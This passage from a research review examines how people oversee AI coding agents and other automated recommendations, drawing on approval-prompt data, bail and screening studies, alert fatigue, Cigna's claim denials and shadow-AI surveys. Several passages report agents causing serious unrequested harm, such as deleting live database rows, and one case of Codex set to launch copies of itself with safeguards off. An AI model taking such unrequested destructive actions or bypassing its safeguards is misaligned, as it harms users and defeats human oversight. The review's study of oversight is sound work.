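A plan is easier to judge because it concerns the user's own goal. Users also benefit directly from reading it, since a bad plan could waste hours of their time. The way products present information adds to the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed permission designs and found that plans and proposed file changes came with the richest information. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

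But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a harmful action, and nobody knows what share of the plans deserved rejection. The 39% is evidence that people pay attention to plans, but not that they judge them well.

Independent records also show people scrutinising an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to log them publicly. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An AI model sorted the messages into these categories, and people who volunteer their logs may be more engaged than most.

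Users mostly object to poor work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

In the same survey, developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. Reading the finished code doesn't make up for careless approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

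Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

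Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

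About 77% of survey respondents said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, as people deliberately saving effort would. But reviewers who skim have to notice that a request is risky before they can slow down for it, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous one. Since people may overstate their own care, the survey is better evidence of what they think they should do than of which risky requests they catch.

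### Standing permissions as a workaround

Users who find the prompts tiresome can turn many of them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Some rules are narrow, such as one for running a project's tests, but others allow any command beginning with `python`. Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete a folder or send files elsewhere.

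Anthropic says that 5% allow every command outright and another 43% have these broad rules, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Depending on the answer, between about 24% and 48% of users have given the agent nearly unlimited permission. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that switches off approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules forbidding particular commands still apply, and a few actions still aren't approved automatically. Some of these sessions may run on disposable machines where an agent can do little harm. But when an agent has access to real files, nobody checks individual commands before they run. If a quarter of all dangerous commands arose in sessions with the prompts off, and people caught 13.6%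 of the rest, they would catch about 10% overall.

OpenAI has seen similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" who allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards turned off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, though the sample was very small.

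The security company UpGuard (2026) examined more than 18,000 Claude Code settings files that developers had made public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to SecurityBrief UK, one in five allowed unrestricted file deletion. UpGuard sells security services, and people who publish their settings may be less cautious than others. A permission in a file also doesn't show that the agent ever used it. Damage does occur, though, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

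Experienced users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier analysis of Claude Code's records. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The share of turns they interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That works when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but it is too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in half a second.

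People who aren't programmers may be less eager to give up approval prompts. A third group in Yan's trial could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Choosing to be asked didn't make them stricter, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and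 2.4% of those with the automated check.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including every harmful session, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group.

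Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because a mistake there would do serious damage. That would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. But people may also have used the automated check for longer tasks, which give the agent more chances to do harm. In that case, the check's true advantage would be larger than the measured one.

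Grading manual sessions is a further difficulty, because the user may have clicked "yes" to the command that caused the harm. The grading model has to decide whether that click counts as asking for it. In other manual sessions, a standing rule may have let the harmful command through without a prompt, so the harm would reflect the user's earlier choice of rule rather than a failure to read a request.

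Unlike the trial, the comparison comes from real projects with real losses, and the difference is in the same direction as in the trial. To measure it properly, Anthropic would have to assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their sessions, including those its safety systems never flagged.

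## Records of professionals working with AI recommendations

Recruiters, social workers, judges and doctors were working with computer recommendations long before programmers began approving the actions of AI agents. In some of these jobs, researchers can find out afterwards whether the professional or the recommendation was right, for example by checking whether a released defendant returned to court. The people studied were doing their normal work, or something very close to it. But much of the software is older than today's AI, and some of it is a fixed rule or points score simple enough to work out by hand.

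### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates and gave each of them 44 job applications. They had to decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described people who had taken a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

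He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three tools, and told those with a tool roughly how often it was right. Two of the tools were realistic prediction programs that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The third gave the right answer every time. Recruiters got feedback on 12 practice applications, then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The figures for recruiters below are approximate, because they come from adding estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

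| Tool | Tool alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds | – |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect answers | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua explains the idea with a simple model. A recruiter can accept the tool's answer or work out her own, which takes effort. Suppose the effort is worth it to her only if the tool has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. She will work out her own answers if the tool is wrong 25% of the time, but accept the tool's answers if it is wrong 15% of the time. If her own answers were always right, she would score 100% with the weaker tool and 85% with the stronger one.

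Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application when they had the weaker AI, which fits this model. They did not clearly open more sections of the applications, the other measure of effort. They were also not clearly more accurate, since the gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance. The difference came close to statistical significance only on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision.

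The model also assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were right less often than either realistic tool. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters with the stronger AI would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, so their overrides lowered their score by about 11 points. Even recruiters given perfect answers rejected about 15% of them. Collins adds that the instructions described the stronger AI more favourably, so this wording, as well as the stated accuracy, may have affected recruiters. He expects the difference in time to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy.

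The figures for the weaker AI are also hard to reconcile with each other. To be right 75% of the time while following only 53% of its advice, recruiters would have had to reject about 95% of its wrong answers but only 31% of its right ones. People who score 72% on their own are unlikely to manage that. The experiment gives good reason to think that people spend less time checking a tool they believe is reliable, but it doesn't do much to support buying a less accurate one.

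### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examines how staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls reporting suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them scores from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from government records to estimate how likely a child was to be the subject of another report or to be removed from home. A software fault made it possible to study real errors in these scores, when introducing errors deliberately would have been unethical.

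The fault fed wrong information into the model, often zeros where the records showed other values. Most of the resulting errors were small. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent families for investigation almost 60% of the time if the score was lower than it should have been, and around 30% of the time otherwise. They had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score understated. Social workers who visited the families agreed, opening a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

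Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. For the families it scored as riskiest, the software displayed a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Screeners sent 66% of all families with this label for investigation, and 57% of those who had the label only because of the fault. The label therefore still influenced screeners when it was wrong, although some of these families may have needed investigation for other reasons.

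The screeners had heard the calls, could look up the correct records in the county's database, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who had always worked with the score would do as well. The "correct" score was only what the model should have displayed, and it may still have been a poor prediction for a particular child. The study shows that screeners partly corrected for faulty data, but it does not show that they could improve on a model that was working properly.

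### Bail judges who did worse than a points score

Most judges in a large city on the US east coast failed to improve on a bail tool that was working as intended. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020 in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The tool recommended either release or detention by adding up points for facts such as age and previous convictions, rather than by using modern AI. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

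By law, the judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. This makes their success easier to measure than that of most professionals. But a strict judge will have fewer released defendants who miss court or are rearrested simply because she releases fewer risky people. And if she detains someone the tool would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court.

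Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

For the second problem, the researchers relied on the court assigning cases to the judges on a shift more or less at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. The researchers plotted judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

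On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

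The comparison with random release depends heavily on the estimate for detained defendants. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that this rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Total incidents would still have risen, from about 13.2 to about 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been released.

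### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and histories. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool ignored, such as a note about mental illness. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions using only the facts that went into the score. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the extra information helped them, but the other judges did worse than the model of theirs.

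The less successful judges gave too much weight to some facts, such as an address in another state, and too little to warning signs in the report that did predict misconduct. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the less successful judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones placed more on mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and what the defendant could afford to pay.

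Years of experience made no clear difference, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group. Performance was fairly consistent over time. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second half. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify with confidence which were in the best 10%, so these explanations of why some judges did better are only suggestive.

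The call screeners were better placed than the judges to make useful overrides. They had listened to the caller and could look up records that contradicted the score. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that contained many of the facts the score was based on, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. An override is more likely to help if the reviewer knows something relevant that the tool lacks or has wrong. A reviewer who only weighs the same facts differently has to predict better than the tool for her overrides to help.

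The screeners might have been no better than the judges at accepting correct scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people treated wrong scores differently from right ones, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether a judge's overrides, taken together, reduced misconduct. A reviewer who catches some data errors can pass the first test but still fail the second by rejecting too many sound recommendations.

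### Doctors who ignore repeated alerts

Medical software interrupts doctors with alerts, such as vaccine reminders and warnings that two drugs may interact. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. Fixed rules triggered these alerts, for example when a patient of a certain age hadn't had a recommended test.

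The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two more would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by about 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

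Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over time, as it would if people stopped noticing a familiar message. But they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results suggest that the number of pointless alerts matters more than how long a doctor has been seeing them.

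The study mainly compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients or differed in other ways. It also couldn't establish which alerts deserved a response. For example, a doctor who dismisses the fourth reminder about a vaccine that the patient has refused is making a sensible decision. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about something that wasn't a priority just then.

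Constant interruptions can also lead staff to disable a safeguard. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from such monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff switched alarms off because earlier ones had exhausted the nurses.

Doctors who ignore a computer's alert and people who approve an AI agent's command without reading it are both choosing the click that lets them get on with their work. A low rate of accepting the computer's advice can therefore be as much a sign of inattention as a high one.

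### Bulk denials at Cigna

In the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that the US health insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. The software flagged claims that didn't match, and doctors signed off on the payment denials in batches. This system, called PxDx, was a matching rule and not modern AI. Cigna had reportedly adopted it more than a decade earlier.

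The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* reports that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, whereas reading each file for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. In response to a California lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". It said it used the process for common, low-cost tests and treatments, both to pay claims and to determine whether the services were medically necessary. In a similar Connecticut case, Cigna argued that the plaintiffs relied on a "misleading"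 article and misunderstood how the company denies claims, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

The California court has not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let some of the patients sue for unfair competition and for breach of Cigna's duty to act in their interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary. The judge dismissed the claims for the denied benefits but let the patients revise them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

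Three of the six named patients dropped out because the judge accepted Cigna's argument that they had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A fourth left on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) with the company. The remaining two also want to represent other patients. Later in August, both sides proposed a timetable in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two patients would argue to represent others in October 2026, and the written arguments would continue until March 2027.

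The speed of the denials is strong evidence that doctors weren't examining each patient's file, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because some treatments may have fallen outside the patient's plan. Appeals would reveal some of the mistakes, but former employees told the reporters that Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill rather than take the trouble to appeal. A low number of successful appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the rule was accurate.

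### Whether doctors lose skill

Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills that machines exercised for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured this among doctors who perform colonoscopies, during which AI can highlight suspicious spots on the video. Sánchez reports that, after the doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before.

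The study compared examinations before and after AI was introduced, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the result. The later patients may have been younger or healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors may also have used AI for the patients they considered most likely to have adenomas, which would leave patients who seemed less likely to have them for the examinations without it. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further testing, not a demonstrated effect.

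Detection rates also vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 40.4% of patients in one randomised trial that Sánchez describes and 20.3% in another. A modest change in which patients came for an examination could therefore account for a difference of six points. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test both groups without it on similar patients.

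This study was the only one of the nine main studies in Sánchez's October 2026 review to examine whether doctors keep their unaided skill after using AI. The search was not exhaustive, but a single study is weak support for how confidently some people discuss the problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says that in many cases reviewers could no longer do the job without AI, but it gives no measurements of people before and after they started using AI.

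In the same two trials, AI raised adenoma detection to 54.8% and 29.1%. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that always has working AI may still find more adenomas than it did before it used AI. The loss would matter most when the AI is unavailable or misses something the doctor would once have spotted.

### What acceptance rates and outcomes leave out

As with the logs of people approving AI agents' actions, a high acceptance rate can mean that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking it. It can also mean that people want to avoid the trouble that disagreeing would cause. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the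 judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if that person commits a crime.

Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct hardly changed, so being answerable to the public made these judges follow the tool more without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

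People may also keep following a tool after its owner has changed what it recommends. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes officers deciding whether to hold people in immigration detention. After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, the officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often. Their supervisors largely cancelled out this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. In such a workplace, a second reviewer makes it harder to depart from the tool's recommendations.

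Widespread use is not evidence that a tool works well, either. Sánchez describes a model already in use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it independently found a decline in its performance that routine use had not revealed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time; guessing would achieve 50%.

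Few of these records involve language models. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, the one in which doctors gained almost nothing from GPT-4, and it used written cases rather than the doctors' own patients. The results for points scores and fixed rules may not carry over to chatbots, because a bail judge can see every fact that went into a score, whereas a chatbot can give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer.

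Outcomes are the best check on whether people were right to accept or reject advice, but they are often missing for the option people turned down, which can make a bad decision look good. For example, if a judge wrongly detains a harmless defendant, the record shows only that the defendant caused no trouble.

Breast screening avoids part of this problem, because a cancer that doctors miss will often cause symptoms before the next appointment. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two doctors read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Doctors using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), so the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers.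 However, the trial compared two ways of organising the work, so its totals can't be used to work out how often a doctor caught a mistake by the AI.

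## Surveys and interviews on how employees treat AI rules

Unapproved AI use, which many writers call "shadow AI", is employees' use of AI tools outside their employer's rules or knowledge. Researchers mostly have to study it by asking people. An employer's logs cover the AI tools it provides, but they usually miss a chatbot that an employee opens on her own phone, and they don't show why she opened it. Unapproved use matters for oversight because an organisation can't assign a reviewer to a tool it doesn't know about.

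### Broken rules and hidden use

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, carried out between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and the consulting firm KPMG paid for part of it. About 32,000 respondents had jobs. Those who used AI at work answered questions that began "At your work, how often have you…" by choosing never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often.

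| What AI users said they had done at work | Rarely | Sometimes or more often | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 13% | 31% | 44% |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 14% | 34% | 48% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 18% | 38% | 56% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 24% | 42% | 66% |
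| Made mistakes in their work because of AI | 25% | 31% | 56% |

The study's headline figures count every answer except "never" and leave out the 27% of employees who never used AI at work. If everyone else answered these questions, about 32% of all employees had broken AI rules, and about 23% had done so at least sometimes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the 44% figure without either qualification. It also cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Those are probably the tasks where a manager would most want to check AI output.

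AI users were most likely to report breaches where their employer had banned generative AI. There, 67% did, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The comparison leaves out anyone who stopped using AI because of a ban, so it can't show that bans are ineffective, as Gillespie and colleagues suggest they may be.

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has no AI policy. Of the 600 who use AI, 198 (33%) break some rule. The company then bans AI, and the number of users falls to 200, of whom 134 (67%) break the rules. The rate has doubled, but the number of rule-breakers has fallen by about a third. A ban also turns harmless uses, such as asking ChatGPT to suggest a title for a presentation, into breaches.

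Later research has mostly been smaller or less direct. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reviews industry surveys and also finds that employees widely use AI without approval, but much of its evidence comes from vendors, who have a commercial reason to find a large problem.

### Unclear rules, poor tools and pressure to deliver

Many employees don't know what the rules are. In the Melbourne survey, 34% said their organisation had a policy or guidance on using generative AI, 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had neither and 19% didn't know. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in one software organisation, also includes interview notes describing staff who were unsure whether they could use sensitive work information with AI tools. As the paper points out, the notes don't establish whether a relevant policy existed. The organisation may have had a clear rule that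 these employees had never read.

The same staff asked for tools suitable for sensitive information. An employee who has no such tool must either do the work without AI or risk using a public one. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of people who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided.

A ban on AI can also burden some employees much more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it. One said they couldn't press "a bunch of buttons" to find a chat message during a meeting while everyone waited. Another, who occasionally supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use when it seemed to improve the work and the colleague seemed responsible.

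Managers who judge people by their output can weaken a rule without speaking against it. Employees also feel the pressure to produce. Almost half of those in the Melbourne survey worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. People under more strain at work also reported somewhat more careless use of AI (a correlation of 0.31).

### Workarounds that people think are safe

Employees who break security rules may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many also broke the company's rules, usually because following them would have slowed or stopped their work.

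Forty-seven employees said security measures slowed them down, and 53 said the measures had blocked a task. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick, moved them to another computer and then deleted them from the stick. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords they rarely used, and took some care to protect the paper. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts because getting access took so long. One new team member received his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

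These home-made measures are examples of shadow security. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that they can give people a false sense of safety, because employees protect the company only against the risks they understand. For example, someone could lose the memory stick before deleting the files. Similarly, an employee might remove a client's name from a contract before pasting it into a public chatbot, but leave in the address, price and signing date, which could still identify the client.

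The company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied had left much of its security to line managers. Fifty-seven employees said they learned about security by talking to their manager or colleagues, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees said that problems they reported seemed to go unnoticed. The researchers advise companies to treat workarounds as evidence of which rules don't fit the work, since punishing employees for them wouldn't fix the cause.

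The interviews probably make employees look more conscientious than they are. The researchers interviewed people who answered an invitation in the company newsletter, and people who care about security may have been more willing to reply. Employees explaining to a researcher why they broke a rule also have a reason to mention the precautions they took.

### Justifications for breaking rules

Criminologists have long argued that people can accept a rule and still break it if they have an excuse that removes the guilt. Siponen and Vance applied this idea to office security in *Neutralization* (2010). They described a fictional employee who breaks a rule, for example by copying a customer database to an unencrypted memory stick so that he can work while travelling. Respondents said how likely they were to do the same and how far they agreed with six kinds of justification.

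| Justification | Example | Correlation with intention to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loyalty | It gets the job done | 0.66 |
| Necessity | The deadline is tight | 0.57 |
| Good record | My hard work makes up for it | 0.55 |
| No injury | It does no harm | 0.53 |
| Bad rule | The policy is unreasonable | 0.45 |
| No responsibility | I'm not sure what the policy is | 0.34 |

Agreement that getting the job done excuses a breach shared about 44% of its variation (the squared correlation) with the intention to break the rule, compared with about 12% for agreement that an unclear policy excuses a breach. If this carries over to AI, a company might gain more from providing an approved tool that lets people finish their work than from rewriting its policy.

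These correlations don't show that excuses cause breaches. Respondents answered both sets of questions in the same survey, and someone who already intends to copy the database has a reason to agree that doing so is fine.

A later study also cast doubt on whether threats of punishment deter violations. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, surveyed 615 employees of one multinational across 48 countries. Neither formal penalties nor the disapproval of others significantly predicted whether people said they would break the policy, once the model included moral beliefs, shame and justifications. The strongest predictor was the belief that breaking it was morally wrong. But only about 12% of the employees who may have seen the invitation took part, and the study measured intentions, not actual breaches.

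Vestman (2020) concluded in a Finnish doctoral thesis that employees don't necessarily use these justifications. This may be because people need an excuse only if they realise they are breaking a rule. Over half of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed, so some may have felt they had nothing to justify.

### Confidence in AI and reported checking

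About half of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output or considering its limits. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked about particular pieces of work instead. They collected 936 examples from 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used AI at least once a week.

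People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own skills reported more. The critical thinking they described was mostly verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and guiding the task. In the Melbourne survey, people who trusted AI more also reported less critical engagement, while those who rated their AI skills highly reported more.

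Neither study tested whether this checking caught any errors. Thinking less about an answer is sensible if the AI is nearly always right, and careful thought doesn't help someone who can't recognise the AI's mistakes. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to ability, as the heart-sound experiment showed.

### How developers say they supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss their work. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

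The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers watched so little partly because they had already divided the work into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly and that were easy to test afterwards.

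How closely the developers reviewed an agent's code depended on what they were building. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because the agents produced so much code and the developers hadn't written it themselves. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to read everything again, since the agent might have changed something else.

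The two shortcuts described earlier, relying on the agent's plan and relying on passed tests, also come from this study. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) likewise found that some developers focused their supervision on planning. Some had several agents help write the plan and looked for weak points where the agents disagreed. A better plan leaves fewer gaps for the agent to fill by guessing, but developers can't tell from the plan whether the agent later departed from it.

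### The people who run AI governance

In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 55% of employees in advanced economies whose organisations used AI said that somebody was accountable for overseeing it, compared with 72% in emerging economies. Interviews with people who oversee AI suggest that they may have little power to change a product.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed people working on responsible AI in industry. Many said their organisations acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. They also said their organisations lacked suitable measures of success and seldom rewarded responsible AI work in performance reviews.

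For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, and found similar obstacles. Companies prioritised product launches, and ethical benefits were hard to express in the metrics they used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships through which these workers learned about products. Workers who raised a problem took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group. Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, meaning a gap between a company's ethics policies, its practices and their outcomes.

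Prevented harm is harder to measure than increased sales. In a hypothetical case, a product manager who launches a chatbot feature can report that sales rose by 3%. A governance officer who delays the launch for a month to fix a privacy fault can report only the lost sales, because the leak she prevented never happened. An officer who can't delay a launch lacks causal power by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, and one who hears about the launch a week later lacks epistemic access.

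Both studies predate the widespread use of AI agents. People who are frustrated with their employer may also be more willing to talk to researchers. The Melbourne survey offers more recent but indirect evidence. Employees who reported stronger AI governance at work also reported slightly more critical engagement with AI, but critical engagement was linked almost four times as strongly to their own AI literacy.

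### Where answers and behaviour differ

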